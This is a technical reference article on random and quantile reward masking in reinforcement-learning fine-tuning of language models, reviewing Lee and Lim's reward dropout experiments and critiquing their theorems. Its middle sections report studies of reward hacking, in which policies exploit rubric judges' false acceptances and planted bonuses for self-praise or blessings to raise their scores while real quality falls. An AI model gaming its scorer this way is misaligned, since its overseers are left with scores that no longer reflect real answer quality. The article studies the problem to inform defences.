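# Random masking of reward signals in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of language models

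## What is a reward mask, and what is it meant to prevent?

Reinforcement learning is a standard way to fine-tune a language model after it has learned to predict text. The model writes answers to prompts, a scorer gives each answer a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward answers more likely. A reward mask is a list of zeros and ones that marks which rewards, or which parts of a reward, count at a given training step. Under random masking, the algorithm draws a new random list at every step.

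Reward masking borrows from dropout, which switches off random units inside a neural network during training. Researchers who mask rewards hope the model will stay close to ordinary text and learn fewer tricks that raise the score without improving the answer. Lee and Lim studied masks over whole rewards in *Reward Dropout Improves Control* (2023) and *Towards Pareto-Efficient RLHF* (2024), focusing mostly on the balance between reward and natural text. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), Yang, Guo and colleagues remove random items from the checklists that produce a reward, aiming to reduce tricks that exploit the scoring.

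### From a reward to a change in the model

The policy is the language model under training, seen as a probability distribution over answers. Write $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. A policy-gradient update changes $\theta$ in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(R(x,y)-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

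where $R$ is the reward and $b$ a baseline, such as the average reward. *DORB* (2020), a paper on combining several rewards in text generation, uses this form for whole generated texts; the baseline is there to reduce the variance of the estimate. In words: sample an answer, see how far its reward lies above or below the baseline, and make the answer more or less probable in proportion. The scorer's opinion enters the update only through the number $R$, so anyone who alters that number alters what the model learns.

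Left alone, this procedure has no reason to keep the text natural. Most training therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[R(x,y)]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

KL divergence is the average of $\log\pi_\theta-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the policy favours text that is improbable under the reference model. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between reward and KL divergence. *Generalists vs. Specialists* (2024) describes the objective as lying between the reference model and a collapsed policy that puts all its probability on a single reward-maximising text.

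Many recent experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from the *DeepSeekMath* paper. GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward $\mu$ from each answer's reward $R_i$, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$. This gives the group-relative advantage, $A_i=(R_i-\mu)/\sigma$, which replaces $R-b$ in the update. If four answers receive rewards of 1.0, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the advantages are about +1.67, −0.33, −0.33 and −1. The update makes the first answer more probable and the other three less probable, even though all four received positive rewards. Halving every reward would leave the advantages unchanged, so a mask affects the GRPO update only if it changes how the answers to one prompt compare.

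When a prompt's answers all score nearly the same, dividing by the standard deviation makes their small differences count as much as large differences on other prompts. If the scorer is unreliable, those small differences may be mostly error. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) discusses this bias, and some variants leave the division out, as Jung (2026) does in *Dropout-GRPO*.

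### When a higher score means a worse answer

The reward is nearly always a stand-in for something harder to measure. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when training optimizes hard for a stand-in. They needed a "true" score that took little compute to obtain at any point, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences between pairs of answers, then trained the policy against one of these. Training tries to raise the smaller model's rating, called the proxy score. The large model's rating is the gold score, which the policy never trains on.

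At first both scores rose. Then the gold score turned down while the proxy score kept climbing. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as the distance from the initial policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

$$R_{\mathrm{gold}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

with constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that depend on the proxy model. A little calculus puts the peak at $d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, and the curve is back at zero, the initial policy's level, at $e\cdot d^*$. If the fit holds that far out, a run that travels about 2.7 times the best distance has lost everything it gained.

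This falling stretch is reward over-optimisation, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines as a regime in which more proxy reward strictly decreases true reward. It is usually called reward hacking when the policy gets there by exploiting the scorer. Over-optimisation can also happen without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to methods that train directly on preference data, with GPT-4's judgements as the gold score.

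In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the KL penalty mostly didn't solve this problem. It raised the proxy score at a given distance from the initial policy but left the gold score at that distance unchanged, so it acted like stopping the run early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings.

They also separate two kinds of error in the proxy. The first is independent, well-behaved noise added to the gold score. If this is the only error, selecting for the proxy partly selects for noise, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy predicts, but it keeps rising. They think the most likely cause of a fall in the gold score is the second kind, a relation that holds for ordinary answers and breaks for extreme ones. For instance, longer answers may really be better in the training data, but this may stop being true once the policy writes answers longer than any the reward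 model was trained on.

### The same failure with rubrics

A rubric looks harder to fool than a single opaque number. It is a list of requirements for an answer to one prompt, each of them a criterion with a weight. A judge, itself a language model, accepts or rejects each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share accepted:

$$R(x,y)=\frac{\sum_k w_k s_k(x,y)}{\sum_k w_k},\qquad s_k\in\{0,1\}.$$

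Rubrics let trainers use reinforcement learning where no answer key exists, such as in medical advice. But *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on unreliable scorers, finds that rubric judges fail mainly by accepting responses they should reject. A policy can exploit these mistakes to earn reward for bad responses.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. In each domain, they did one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. The weak judge agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92% in both domains. Every 25 steps, they took the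 criteria that the training judge had newly begun to accept and computed the weighted share that all three panel models rejected.

Under the weak judge, this share grew from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, according to the panel, the policy did not satisfy most of what it was supposedly learning to satisfy. The share rose similarly in medicine for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark outside the training setup with rubrics written by physicians, the weak-judge policy peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the strong-judge policy was still improving at its last checkpoint.

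The judge made ordinary mistakes. It accepted a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part, credited the answer with a claim it didn't state, or mistook a mention of the right topic for the right claim. These errors became more frequent during training, but their mix barely changed and was similar between judges.

A second result from Mahmoud and colleagues suggests that improving the judge may not fix the problem. A panel of three language models compared the medical policy trained under the strong judge with the model it started from. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when applying the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when judging without it. Training had made answers more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric weight went to things an answer should contain, and very little to things it should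 avoid. A mask can only remove criteria, so it cannot supply the missing ones. All these runs used a single random seed per configuration, and the panel may share blind spots with the judges under study.

Ordinary judges have many biases, so it is hard to tell which one a policy has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by planting the bias themselves. Their environment, CHERRL, adds 0.5 to a clean rubric score whenever a second judge detects a chosen feature: particular words, a set layout, phrases of blessing, or praise of the answer within the answer. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on a medical question dataset and an instruction-following dataset, with one planted bias per run.

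Hacking appeared in six of the eight combinations. The policy began to exploit blessings on medical questions at step 68, but did not begin to exploit self-praise on the instruction data until step 478. Hacking generally began early when the feature was already at least about as common in good answers as in bad ones, so ordinary learning did not work against it. Clean training raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, whereas training with a self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. Training with a bonus for favoured words raised it only to 44.4.

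CHERRL shows that a policy will often find a stable bonus if one exists. It does not show how common such bonuses are in real judges, since the experimenters chose their size. Randomly dropping rubric criteria, in the hope of disrupting whatever the policy exploits, would also leave this bonus in place at every step because it is outside the rubric.

### Losing natural text is a separate problem

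Over-optimisation comes from a flaw in the score, but a policy can also drift away from natural language when the score is accurate about what it measures. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020) calls this "degeneration", meaning that the policy loses too much of the original language model while optimising for reward. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) compared two ways of assigning reward to the words of a text in experiments on generating text with positive sentiment. Both reached about the same sentiment score, but one produced noticeably less natural language.

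Lee and Lim treat the two aims as competing objectives. One is the expected reward. The other, the likelihood objective, is how probable the policy's text is under the reference model, which they call the behaviour model. It resembles the KL penalty without being identical to it, because

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[\log\pi_\theta]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}],$$

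and only the last expectation measures likelihood. The other term measures how concentrated the policy is. A policy that always repeats one very ordinary sentence does well on likelihood and can still be far from the reference model in KL.

An answer's probability under the reference model is weak evidence of whether it deserves a high reward. An answer padded with fluent, irrelevant disclaimers may be quite probable under the reference model and still get an undeserved high score from a rubric judge. An excellent answer to a hard question may be improbable because the reference model could not have written it.

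### What dropout does, and where a mask can go

In *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) tried to reduce overfitting by omitting a random half of a network's feature detectors on each training case, a method called dropout. They explained overfitting as a result of co-adaptation, in which a detector may become useful only in combination with several specific others. Such combinations tend to fit quirks of the training data. If any of the other detectors may be missing, each one has to be useful more generally. Hinton and colleagues also describe dropout as a way to average over a very large number of different networks with little computation. Srivastava and colleagues' 2014 paper on dropout is the other usual reference.

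Applied to rewards, the co-adaptation argument implies that a policy should not be able to rely on any one source of reward. The analogy is loose because detectors in a network adapt to each other, whereas a rubric's criteria stay fixed and only the policy adapts. Yang and colleagues treat the argument as motivating intuition rather than an established mechanism.

A mask can set the whole reward of a sampled text to zero, which differs from leaving the text out of the batch. If a mask zeroed the reward of the best answer in the GRPO example above, the four rewards would become 0, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the update would lower that answer's probability the most. Without a baseline, a text with zero reward contributes nothing to the gradient.

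A finer mask removes individual criteria from a reward, so every answer still gets a score, but from a shorter rubric. If a policy has learned to open each answer with a tidy summary because one criterion rewards good organisation, it gets credit for that at some training steps but not at others.

If the scorer is a neural network that the trainer controls, the trainer can also mask units inside it, so that each step uses a slightly different reward model. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), a paper on image generators, argues that this does not stop reward hacking.

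Unlike a reward mask, dropout inside the policy network disturbs the model that writes the answers and doesn't change how they are scored. Hausknecht and Wagener (2022) showed in *Consistent Dropout for Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning* that this dropout can destabilise training when the random mask differs between writing an answer and learning from it. Jung, however, uses it deliberately to make a model's answers differ.

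The name "reward dropout" can mislead because Lee and Lim mostly use it for a deterministic filter, which this reference calls quantile dropout. The filter sorts the rewards in a batch and sets every reward below a chosen quantile to zero. Given rewards of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 and a dropout rate of one half, quantile dropout always keeps 0.9 and 0.6, while random dropout at the same rate could just as easily keep 0.4 and 0.1. The subtitle of their 2024 paper, "Paying Attention to a Few High-Reward Samples", describes the filter, and their experiments use random masking as the control.

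## Does zeroing whole rewards at random help?

In the experiments that tried it, zeroing whole rewards at random changed almost nothing. Lee and Lim introduced reward dropout in October 2023 in the preprint *A Bi-objective Perspective on Controllable Language Models*, which they revised seven weeks later as *Reward Dropout Improves Control*. In 2024 they published a version with larger models and a changed algorithm. The main task in all of this work is small by current standards. A language model continues a few given words so that the result has a chosen attribute, such as negative sentiment or a sports topic. The experiments include random dropout as a control to test whether it matters which rewards the algorithm zeroes, and they show that it matters a great deal.

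### The algorithm, line by line

The 2024 algorithm uses the policy $\pi_\theta$, the reference model $\beta$ and a fixed classifier $R$ that scores how well a text shows the wanted attribute. One training step goes like this:

1. Take the first few words of a human-written sentence and let the reference model continue them, which gives a text $\tau\sim\beta$. Lee and Lim used four words and a total length of 30 tokens (words or pieces of words).
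2. Score the text by adding its reward to its log-likelihood under the reference model: $r(\tau)=R(\tau)+\ln\beta(\tau)$.
3. Set a share $\gamma$ of the scores in the batch to zero: the lowest ones under quantile dropout, a random selection under random dropout.
4. Change the policy in the direction $\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\beta}\big[\tilde r(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(\tau)\big]$, where $\tilde r$ is the score after step 3.

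Step 4 has no baseline, so zeroed texts drop out of the update.

In Step 1, the reference model generates all the training text, whereas in most reinforcement learning for language models the policy generates its own. Lee and Lim's reasons are that a model trained repeatedly on its own output tends to lose the rarer kinds of text, and that updates from a policy's own samples can be unstable. The standard correction for learning from another model's samples is an importance weight, $\pi_\theta(\tau)/\beta(\tau)$. If the policy gives a text half the probability that the reference model gives it, the text counts half as much. Lee and Lim list a clip on this weight at 1.0 among their settings, but their printed algorithm omits the weight.

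This choice matters for reward hacking. Hacking usually begins when a policy happens to produce an odd answer that the scorer scores too highly, and training then makes that answer more common. Here the policy can learn only from text that the reference model generates. In the 2024 runs, the reference model sampled at a temperature of 0.4, which favours its most probable words. The training text therefore stays fairly ordinary regardless of the mask.

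The sum in step 2 can also be negative even for the best texts, because a text's log-likelihood is negative and falls as the text gets longer. For example, if the reference model writes 26 tokens and gives each a probability of one half, $\ln\beta(\tau)$ is about −18, and adding a classifier score between 0 and 1 leaves the sum negative. The algorithm would then drop every text if the threshold were zero or above. With a quantile threshold, the best texts would survive with negative scores, and the update would make them less probable. Since the reported results improve, Lee and Lim probably rescaled the log-likelihood, but the published algorithm has no such step, so anyone who reimplements the method has to choose a rescaling.

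The November 2023 algorithm avoids this problem because it masks only the reward. Likelihood affects it only because the reference model generates the text. The algorithm also multiplies the masked reward by $\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(\tau)$ instead of $\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(\tau)$, so the two sets of experiments test related but different methods.

### One batch under both masks

Suppose the reference model writes ten texts and the classifier gives them the rewards below. At a dropout rate of 0.8, two rewards remain. The last row shows one possible random draw.

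| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Quantile | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

Without dropout, all of these texts become more probable, including the tenth, because all the rewards are positive and there is no baseline. The policy mostly learns to imitate the reference model, with a tilt towards the better texts. One way to measure the tilt is to average the rewards with each text weighted by its own reward, as it is in the update. This weighted average is 0.65, compared with a plain average of 0.50.

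Both masks zero eight rewards in ten. Quantile dropout raises the weighted average to 0.93 because the policy learns only from the two best texts. Random dropout keeps that same pair in one draw out of 45. The draw in the table gives 0.50, and another might give 0.80, but the figure averages 0.65 over many batches because random zeroing shrinks the average update without changing its direction. Unlike quantile dropout, it therefore doesn't change what kind of text the policy imitates.

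### The 2023 experiments

Lee and Lim used GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, as both the reference model and the policy's starting point. Their five datasets covered sentiment in Yelp reviews, politeness, toxicity in online comments, emotion in everyday dialogue, and news topics. The datasets have 16 attributes, such as "toxic" and "non-toxic", and the method needs a separate policy for each. They sampled about 50,000 texts per dataset and trained for 20 epochs in batches of 256. At a dropout rate of 0.95, about 13 texts in a batch keep their reward.

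They also varied the reference model's decoding method. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, stochastic decoding samples from the model's whole distribution, and top-k decoding samples from the k most probable tokens. The table gives the average reward at the end of training, and the dropout runs used a rate of 0.95.

| Decoding | Dropout | Sentiment | Politeness | Toxicity | Emotion | Topic |
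|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | none | 0.506 | 0.602 | 0.505 | 0.023 | 0.277 |
| | random | 0.514 | 0.663 | 0.512 | 0.024 | 0.304 |
| | quantile | 0.778 | 0.883 | 0.562 | 0.067 | 0.688 |
| Stochastic | none | 0.660 | 0.896 | 0.706 | 0.103 | 0.489 |
| | random | 0.654 | 0.903 | 0.707 | 0.089 | 0.492 |
| | quantile | 0.854 | 0.971 | 0.785 | 0.192 | 0.777 |
| Top-k | none | 0.677 | 0.864 | 0.671 | 0.089 | 0.500 |
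| | random | 0.668 | 0.875 | 0.687 | 0.088 | 0.493 |
| | quantile | 0.858 | 0.963 | 0.741 | 0.145 | 0.770 |

Lee and Lim also ran dropout rates of 0.80 and 0.90, for a total of 45 comparisons between each mask and no dropout. Quantile dropout beat no dropout in all 45, often by a large margin. On news topics with stochastic decoding, it raised the average reward from 0.489 to 0.777, while random dropout raised it only to 0.492.

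Random dropout appears to have no consistent benefit under stochastic and top-k decoding, where it scored higher in 14 of 30 comparisons, lower in 15 and the same in one. For toxicity under top-k decoding, dropout rates of 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 gave scores of 0.665, 0.704 and 0.687, and this spread gives a rough idea of the noise. A difference of 0.02 therefore means little, especially without error bars or repeated runs.

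Randomly discarding 19 out of every 20 rewards barely changed the final reward, which suggests that these runs had far more training signal than they needed.

The exception is greedy decoding, where random dropout beat no dropout in all 15 comparisons, mostly by a small margin. The largest gain was in politeness, from 0.602 to 0.663, where quantile dropout reached 0.883. The 15 comparisons share only five baselines, so they are weaker evidence than the count suggests, but it is unlikely that all five baselines scored low by chance. Lee and Lim note the gain but don't explain it. One guess is that it comes from smaller updates. A greedy reference model always continues the same opening in the same way, and the openings are only two words long, so the policy probably sees many texts repeatedly. Zeroing most rewards would then work like a lower learning rate. The gains for sentiment, politeness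 and topic grow slightly with the dropout rate, which fits this guess. A run with no dropout and a lower learning rate would test it, but the preprint doesn't include one.

The emotion rewards are low under every method. Lee and Lim attribute this to scarce and imbalanced training data, in which one emotion has 123 examples and another has 10,253.

Lee and Lim's human survey can't show whether dropout made the writing better or worse, because all the generated texts came from the best setting, stochastic decoding with quantile dropout, and none came from an undropped or randomly dropped policy. In the survey, 17 people answered 55 items that asked whether a text was real or generated, which of two texts seemed more human, or what a text's sentiment, politeness or topic was. Fewer than half of the answers to the first two kinds were right, compared with over 70% for sentiment and topic labels.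 The texts are also at most 15 tokens long, such as the published positive-sentiment example "The chicken is so delicious, it's a big one," so readers had little to judge.

In a last experiment, Lee and Lim tested only quantile dropout, on four models with 117 to 774 million parameters and two news topics, sport and science/technology. Every dropout rate they tried beat no dropout. Higher rates did better in seven of the eight pairs of model and topic. The exception was XGLM, a multilingual model from Meta, on science/technology, where lower rates did better.

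### The 2024 experiments

In the 2024 paper, Lee and Lim used OPT-6.7B, a Meta model with 6.7 billion parameters, as the reference model. They kept two of the datasets, which cover six attributes: negative and positive sentiment, and news about the world, sport, business and science/technology. For each attribute, they took 50,000 openings, had the reference model continue each one ten times, and trained for five epochs. The classifier was a version of BERT, a 2018 language model from Google.

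Their main measure also changed to the reward plus the likelihood of the policy's text under the reference model. The table averages the published values over the six attributes for a GPT-2 policy with 124 million parameters. Without dropout, the average is 0.677.

| Dropout rate | Random | Quantile |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.677 | 0.785 |
| 0.4 | 0.674 | 0.835 |
| 0.6 | 0.676 | 0.843 |
| 0.8 | 0.672 | 0.860 |

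Random dropout again had no visible effect. Across the individual attributes, it beat no dropout in 11 of 24 comparisons. Lee and Lim expected this because their theoretical case for the method depends on reward plus log-likelihood staying positive, and zeroing scores at random does nothing to satisfy that condition.

Quantile dropout helped in 23 of 24 comparisons. Surprisingly, dropping only the lowest fifth of the scores gives well over half of the total gain. In the invented batch above, dropping the two lowest rewards would raise the weighted average only from 0.65 to 0.68. The added log-likelihood may explain the difference, because it can give a few very improbable texts extremely low scores, and these may dominate the update until the filter removes them. If so, some of the benefit comes from removing low outliers, and the paper's emphasis on "a few high-reward samples" is only part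 of the explanation.

For positive sentiment, the best result came at the lowest rate, 0.2, rather than at 0.8. Lee and Lim attribute this to the classifier. Many neutral reviews in the Yelp data are labeled positive, so a high reward may not identify clearly positive text. Quantile dropout makes the policy depend more on the classifier's top scores, so when those scores are wrong, it concentrates training on the errors.

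#### Larger policies

Lee and Lim repeated the comparison with larger policies, using only quantile dropout at a rate of 0.8. The results are again averages over the six attributes.

| Policy | Layers trained | No dropout | Quantile dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million | all | 0.677 | 0.860 |
| GPT-2, 774 million | all | 0.816 | 0.934 |
| XGLM, 1.7 billion | last only | 0.634 | 0.686 |
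| OPT, 6.7 billion | last only | 0.507 | 0.761 |

Dropout lowered the score in two of the 24 cases, from 0.853 to 0.843 for the larger GPT-2 on business news and from 0.714 to 0.712 for XGLM on science and technology. Lee and Lim suggest that the cause may be catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities as it learns new ones, but differences this small could equally be noise.

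They also write that the smallest model performed best and that smaller models improve more. The averages don't support this. The GPT-2 with 774 million parameters has the highest score, and OPT-6.7B has the largest gain.

The comparison can't isolate the effect of size, because Lee and Lim froze all but the last layer of the two largest models to save memory. A policy that can change only its last layer has less freedom to drift away from natural text or to exploit the classifier, so these runs don't show how the mask affects a large model when all its layers are trained. Lee and Lim argue that this is still a fair test of scaling, since updating the last layer of such a model took about 75 gigabytes, two to four times what it takes to train a small model in full, but memory use doesn't measure how freely a policy can change.

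#### Starting from random parameters

Most policies in this work start from a pretrained model. Lee and Lim also trained a small GPT-2 from random parameters; the reference model was another GPT-2 of the same size. Reward and likelihood both rose with quantile dropout and both fell without it. When the policy started from pretrained parameters, it was less common for both to fall, though this still happened for negative sentiment. They conclude that reward dropout works best on policies without pretraining and could save the cost of pretraining.

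The legend of Lee and Lim's plot labels the dropout runs as reward plus log-likelihood, but the run without dropout as reward plus log-likelihood minus $\ln\pi_\theta(\tau)$. The extra term rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many texts. If the labels describe what each run optimised, the runs differ in this term as well as in dropout, so the lack of dropout may not be why the run without it declined. Lee and Lim attribute the decline to the extra term.

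Even a policy that starts from random parameters depends indirectly on pretraining, because it learns from text that a pretrained model wrote.

#### Overlap with human text

Lee and Lim also compared the generated text with human-written text using three standard measures of overlap. BLEU is roughly the share of generated word sequences that also occur in the human text. ROUGE mainly measures how much of the human text the generated text recovers, and METEOR matches words more flexibly. Reward dropout raised BLEU and METEOR for all six attributes, with average BLEU rising from 0.085 to 0.119 and average METEOR from 0.202 to 0.221. ROUGE-2, which counts pairs of neighbouring words, fell for all six, from an average of 0.204 to 0.166.

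They interpret the rise in BLEU and METEOR as better word choice and the fall in ROUGE as a sign of successful control over style. The second interpretation seems generous, since a drop in overlap could also mean that the text got worse. None of these measures is very informative here, because a four-word opening has many good continuations that share few words with the original sentence.

#### A weaker result on harmlessness

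A classifier can often recognise the attributes discussed so far from a few telltale words. Lee and Lim also trained models on a harder task, responding harmlessly to provocative or dangerous requests. They used Anthropic's harmlessness data, a reward model fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B, and four policies with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They added reward dropout to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy.

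Dropout slightly improved the reward and METEOR but not BLEU or ROUGE. Lee and Lim attribute the small effect to the reward model, which often struggled to judge harm, and they call this dependence a key challenge for the method. They also show results for Direct Preference Optimization, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers and produces no explicit rewards to mask.

The weak result may have another cause. PPO normally compares each reward with an estimate of the expected reward, so a zeroed reward may count as a bad result, as in the earlier example with group-relative advantages, instead of dropping out of the update. Whether this happens depends on where the mask is applied in the calculation, which the paper does not specify.

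### What the experiments leave unmeasured

Every reward in these tables comes from the same classifier or reward model that trained the policy. Lee and Lim therefore report what Gao and colleagues call a proxy score, and they have no gold score. If quantile dropout taught the policy to repeat a few words that the classifier overrates, this would appear in the tables as an improvement. The human labels from the 2023 survey are the closest thing to an independent check, and they cover only one setting.

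The missing gold score also limits what can be concluded from the null result for random dropout. There is no reason to expect a mask that discourages a policy from exploiting its scorer to raise the scorer's rating, and it might well lower it. So the experiments are fairly good evidence that zeroing whole rewards at random doesn't help a policy get more reward, at least for GPT-2 and short texts. They provide almost no evidence on whether it slows reward hacking, and the setup was poorly suited to testing this because the policy learned mostly from another model's ordinary text.

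Lee and Lim claim a Pareto improvement, meaning that neither reward nor likelihood falls while at least one of them rises. The summed score in the 2024 tables can't establish this, because if reward rises by 0.3 and likelihood falls by 0.1, the sum still rises by 0.2. Such trade-offs do occur in their setting. In a 2023 run that started from random parameters, they saw reward and likelihood rise together up to a point, after which reward fell while likelihood kept rising. Their plots show the two quantities separately for a few small models, but the main 2024 comparison between random and quantile dropout gives only the sum.

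Lee and Lim also checked whether quantile dropout benefits texts other than those that keep their scores. In the last batch of training for negative sentiment, some of the dropped texts were among the 20% to which the policy assigned the highest probability. Lee and Lim interpret this as generalisation, since the same parameters determine the probability of every text. The result is only partly good, though, because the filter dropped those texts for their low scores.

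The models are old and small, and Lee and Lim list tests on much larger ones as future work. A limited search, without a full check of citing papers, found no replication or later use of reward dropout. The closest later method it found is Yang and colleagues' rubric dropout.

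## Does the argument that reward dropout protects likelihood hold?

The argument mostly doesn't hold. Lee and Lim derive reward dropout from theorems about two competing objectives, and several steps in those theorems fail on examples with two or three texts. The algorithm may still keep the policy fairly close to the reference model because it trains only on text that the reference model wrote.

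A search found no published criticism of the theorems. Most of the objections rest on the formula for the best policy, which comes from *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022), which Lee and Lim cite. The objections and numerical examples are new calculations from the published formulas.

### The argument as Lee and Lim make it

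Both versions of the theory start from the usual objective with the penalty coefficient $\lambda$ set to 1:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[R(\tau)]-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta),$$

where $\tau$ is a text and $\beta$ the reference model. Lee and Lim compare policies on two numbers, the expected reward $\mathbb{E}_\pi[R(\tau)]$ and the expected likelihood $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\beta(\tau)]$. A policy is Pareto efficient if no Pareto improvement is left, so that raising one number always lowers the other. This is a sensible thing to want. A trainer would gladly take more reward if it cost nothing in natural text.

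The 2023 preprint has three theorems. The first is a "reward upper bound", $\mathbb{E}_\pi[R]\le\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta)$. The second says that at the optimum $R(\tau)=-\ln\beta(\tau)$, so the texts with the highest rewards are the least probable ones and the two objectives conflict. According to the third, a policy with

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R(\tau)]+\mathbb{E}_\pi[\ln\beta(\tau)]>0$$

breaks the upper bound, so it can't be optimal yet and must have room to improve on both objectives. The reference model is fixed, so Lee and Lim conclude that the trainer should change the rewards, and that keeping only a few high ones is the way to make the sum positive.

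The 2024 paper takes a different route to a similar condition. The gradient of $J$ weights each text by a total reward, $R(\tau)+\ln\beta(\tau)-\ln\pi(\tau)$. Lee and Lim argue that learning stops when this total is zero, and that it should stay positive so that the policy doesn't stop at a poor solution. Since $-\ln\pi(\tau)$ is never negative, the total is positive whenever

$$R(\tau)+\ln\beta(\tau)>0\quad\text{for every text }\tau.$$

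They call this a necessary condition for Pareto improvement, and quantile dropout is their way of enforcing it.

### Where learning stops

Korbak and colleagues prove that the best policy for $J$, among all probability distributions over texts, is

$$\pi^*(\tau)=\frac{\beta(\tau)\,e^{R(\tau)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_\tau\beta(\tau)\,e^{R(\tau)}.$$

Here $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. For other values of $\lambda$, $R$ becomes $R/\lambda$. Taking logarithms gives $R(\tau)+\ln\beta(\tau)-\ln\pi^*(\tau)=\ln Z$, so at the optimum the total reward is the same for every text but usually not zero.

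Suppose only two texts exist, with $\beta=(0.8,\,0.2)$ and $R=(0,\,1)$. Then $Z=0.8+0.2e\approx1.344$ and the best policy is about $(0.595,\,0.405)$. The total reward is about $\ln(0.8/0.595)$ for the first text and $1+\ln(0.2/0.405)$ for the second, both of which are approximately $\ln 1.344\approx0.295$. A total reward of zero for both texts would require probabilities of 0.8 and about 0.544, which sum to more than one.

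The mistake in the 2024 derivation is Lee and Lim's claim that the gradient, an average of total reward times $\nabla\ln\pi(\tau)$, can vanish only if one of the two factors is zero. The average can also vanish because its terms cancel. In the example, the policy can be written as a function of the log-odds of the second text. At the optimum, the first text contributes $0.595\times0.295\times(-0.405)\approx-0.071$ to the gradient, and the second contributes $0.405\times0.295\times0.595\approx+0.071$. The gradient is therefore zero, although both total rewards are positive.

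The paper's illustration of Pareto improvement has a related problem. It shows points on the surface where the total reward is zero, going from a reward of −2.00 and a likelihood of 0.07 to 0.50 for both as $\pi$ grows. But the reward and likelihood of a given text don't change during training, because the classifier and the reference model are fixed. Training only changes how often the policy generates each text, and it can't make every text more probable at once.

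### The reward upper bound

The preprint derives the normalised optimum in an appendix but then sets $Z$ to one, and its proof of the upper bound depends on this. It also assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, which is nearly incompatible with setting $Z$ to one. If no reward is negative, every factor $e^{R(\tau)}$ is at least one, so $Z=\sum\beta e^{R}$ is at least $\sum\beta=1$. $Z$ equals one only if the reward is zero for every text the reference model can produce.

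For any less trivial reward, the bound fails before training starts, because a policy that begins as a copy of the reference model has zero KL divergence and a positive expected reward. In the two-text example, the expected reward is 0.2 and the KL divergence is 0 at the start, and they are 0.405 and 0.109 at the optimum.

Putting the constant back repairs the inequality:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R]\le\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta)+\ln Z.$$

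At the two-text optimum this is an equality, since $0.109+0.295\approx0.405$. The repaired version is true and fairly informative, because it gives the minimum distance a policy must move from the reference model to reach a given reward. It doesn't support the preprint's interpretation that a larger KL divergence brings a higher reward, because a policy can move far from the reference model and produce worse text.

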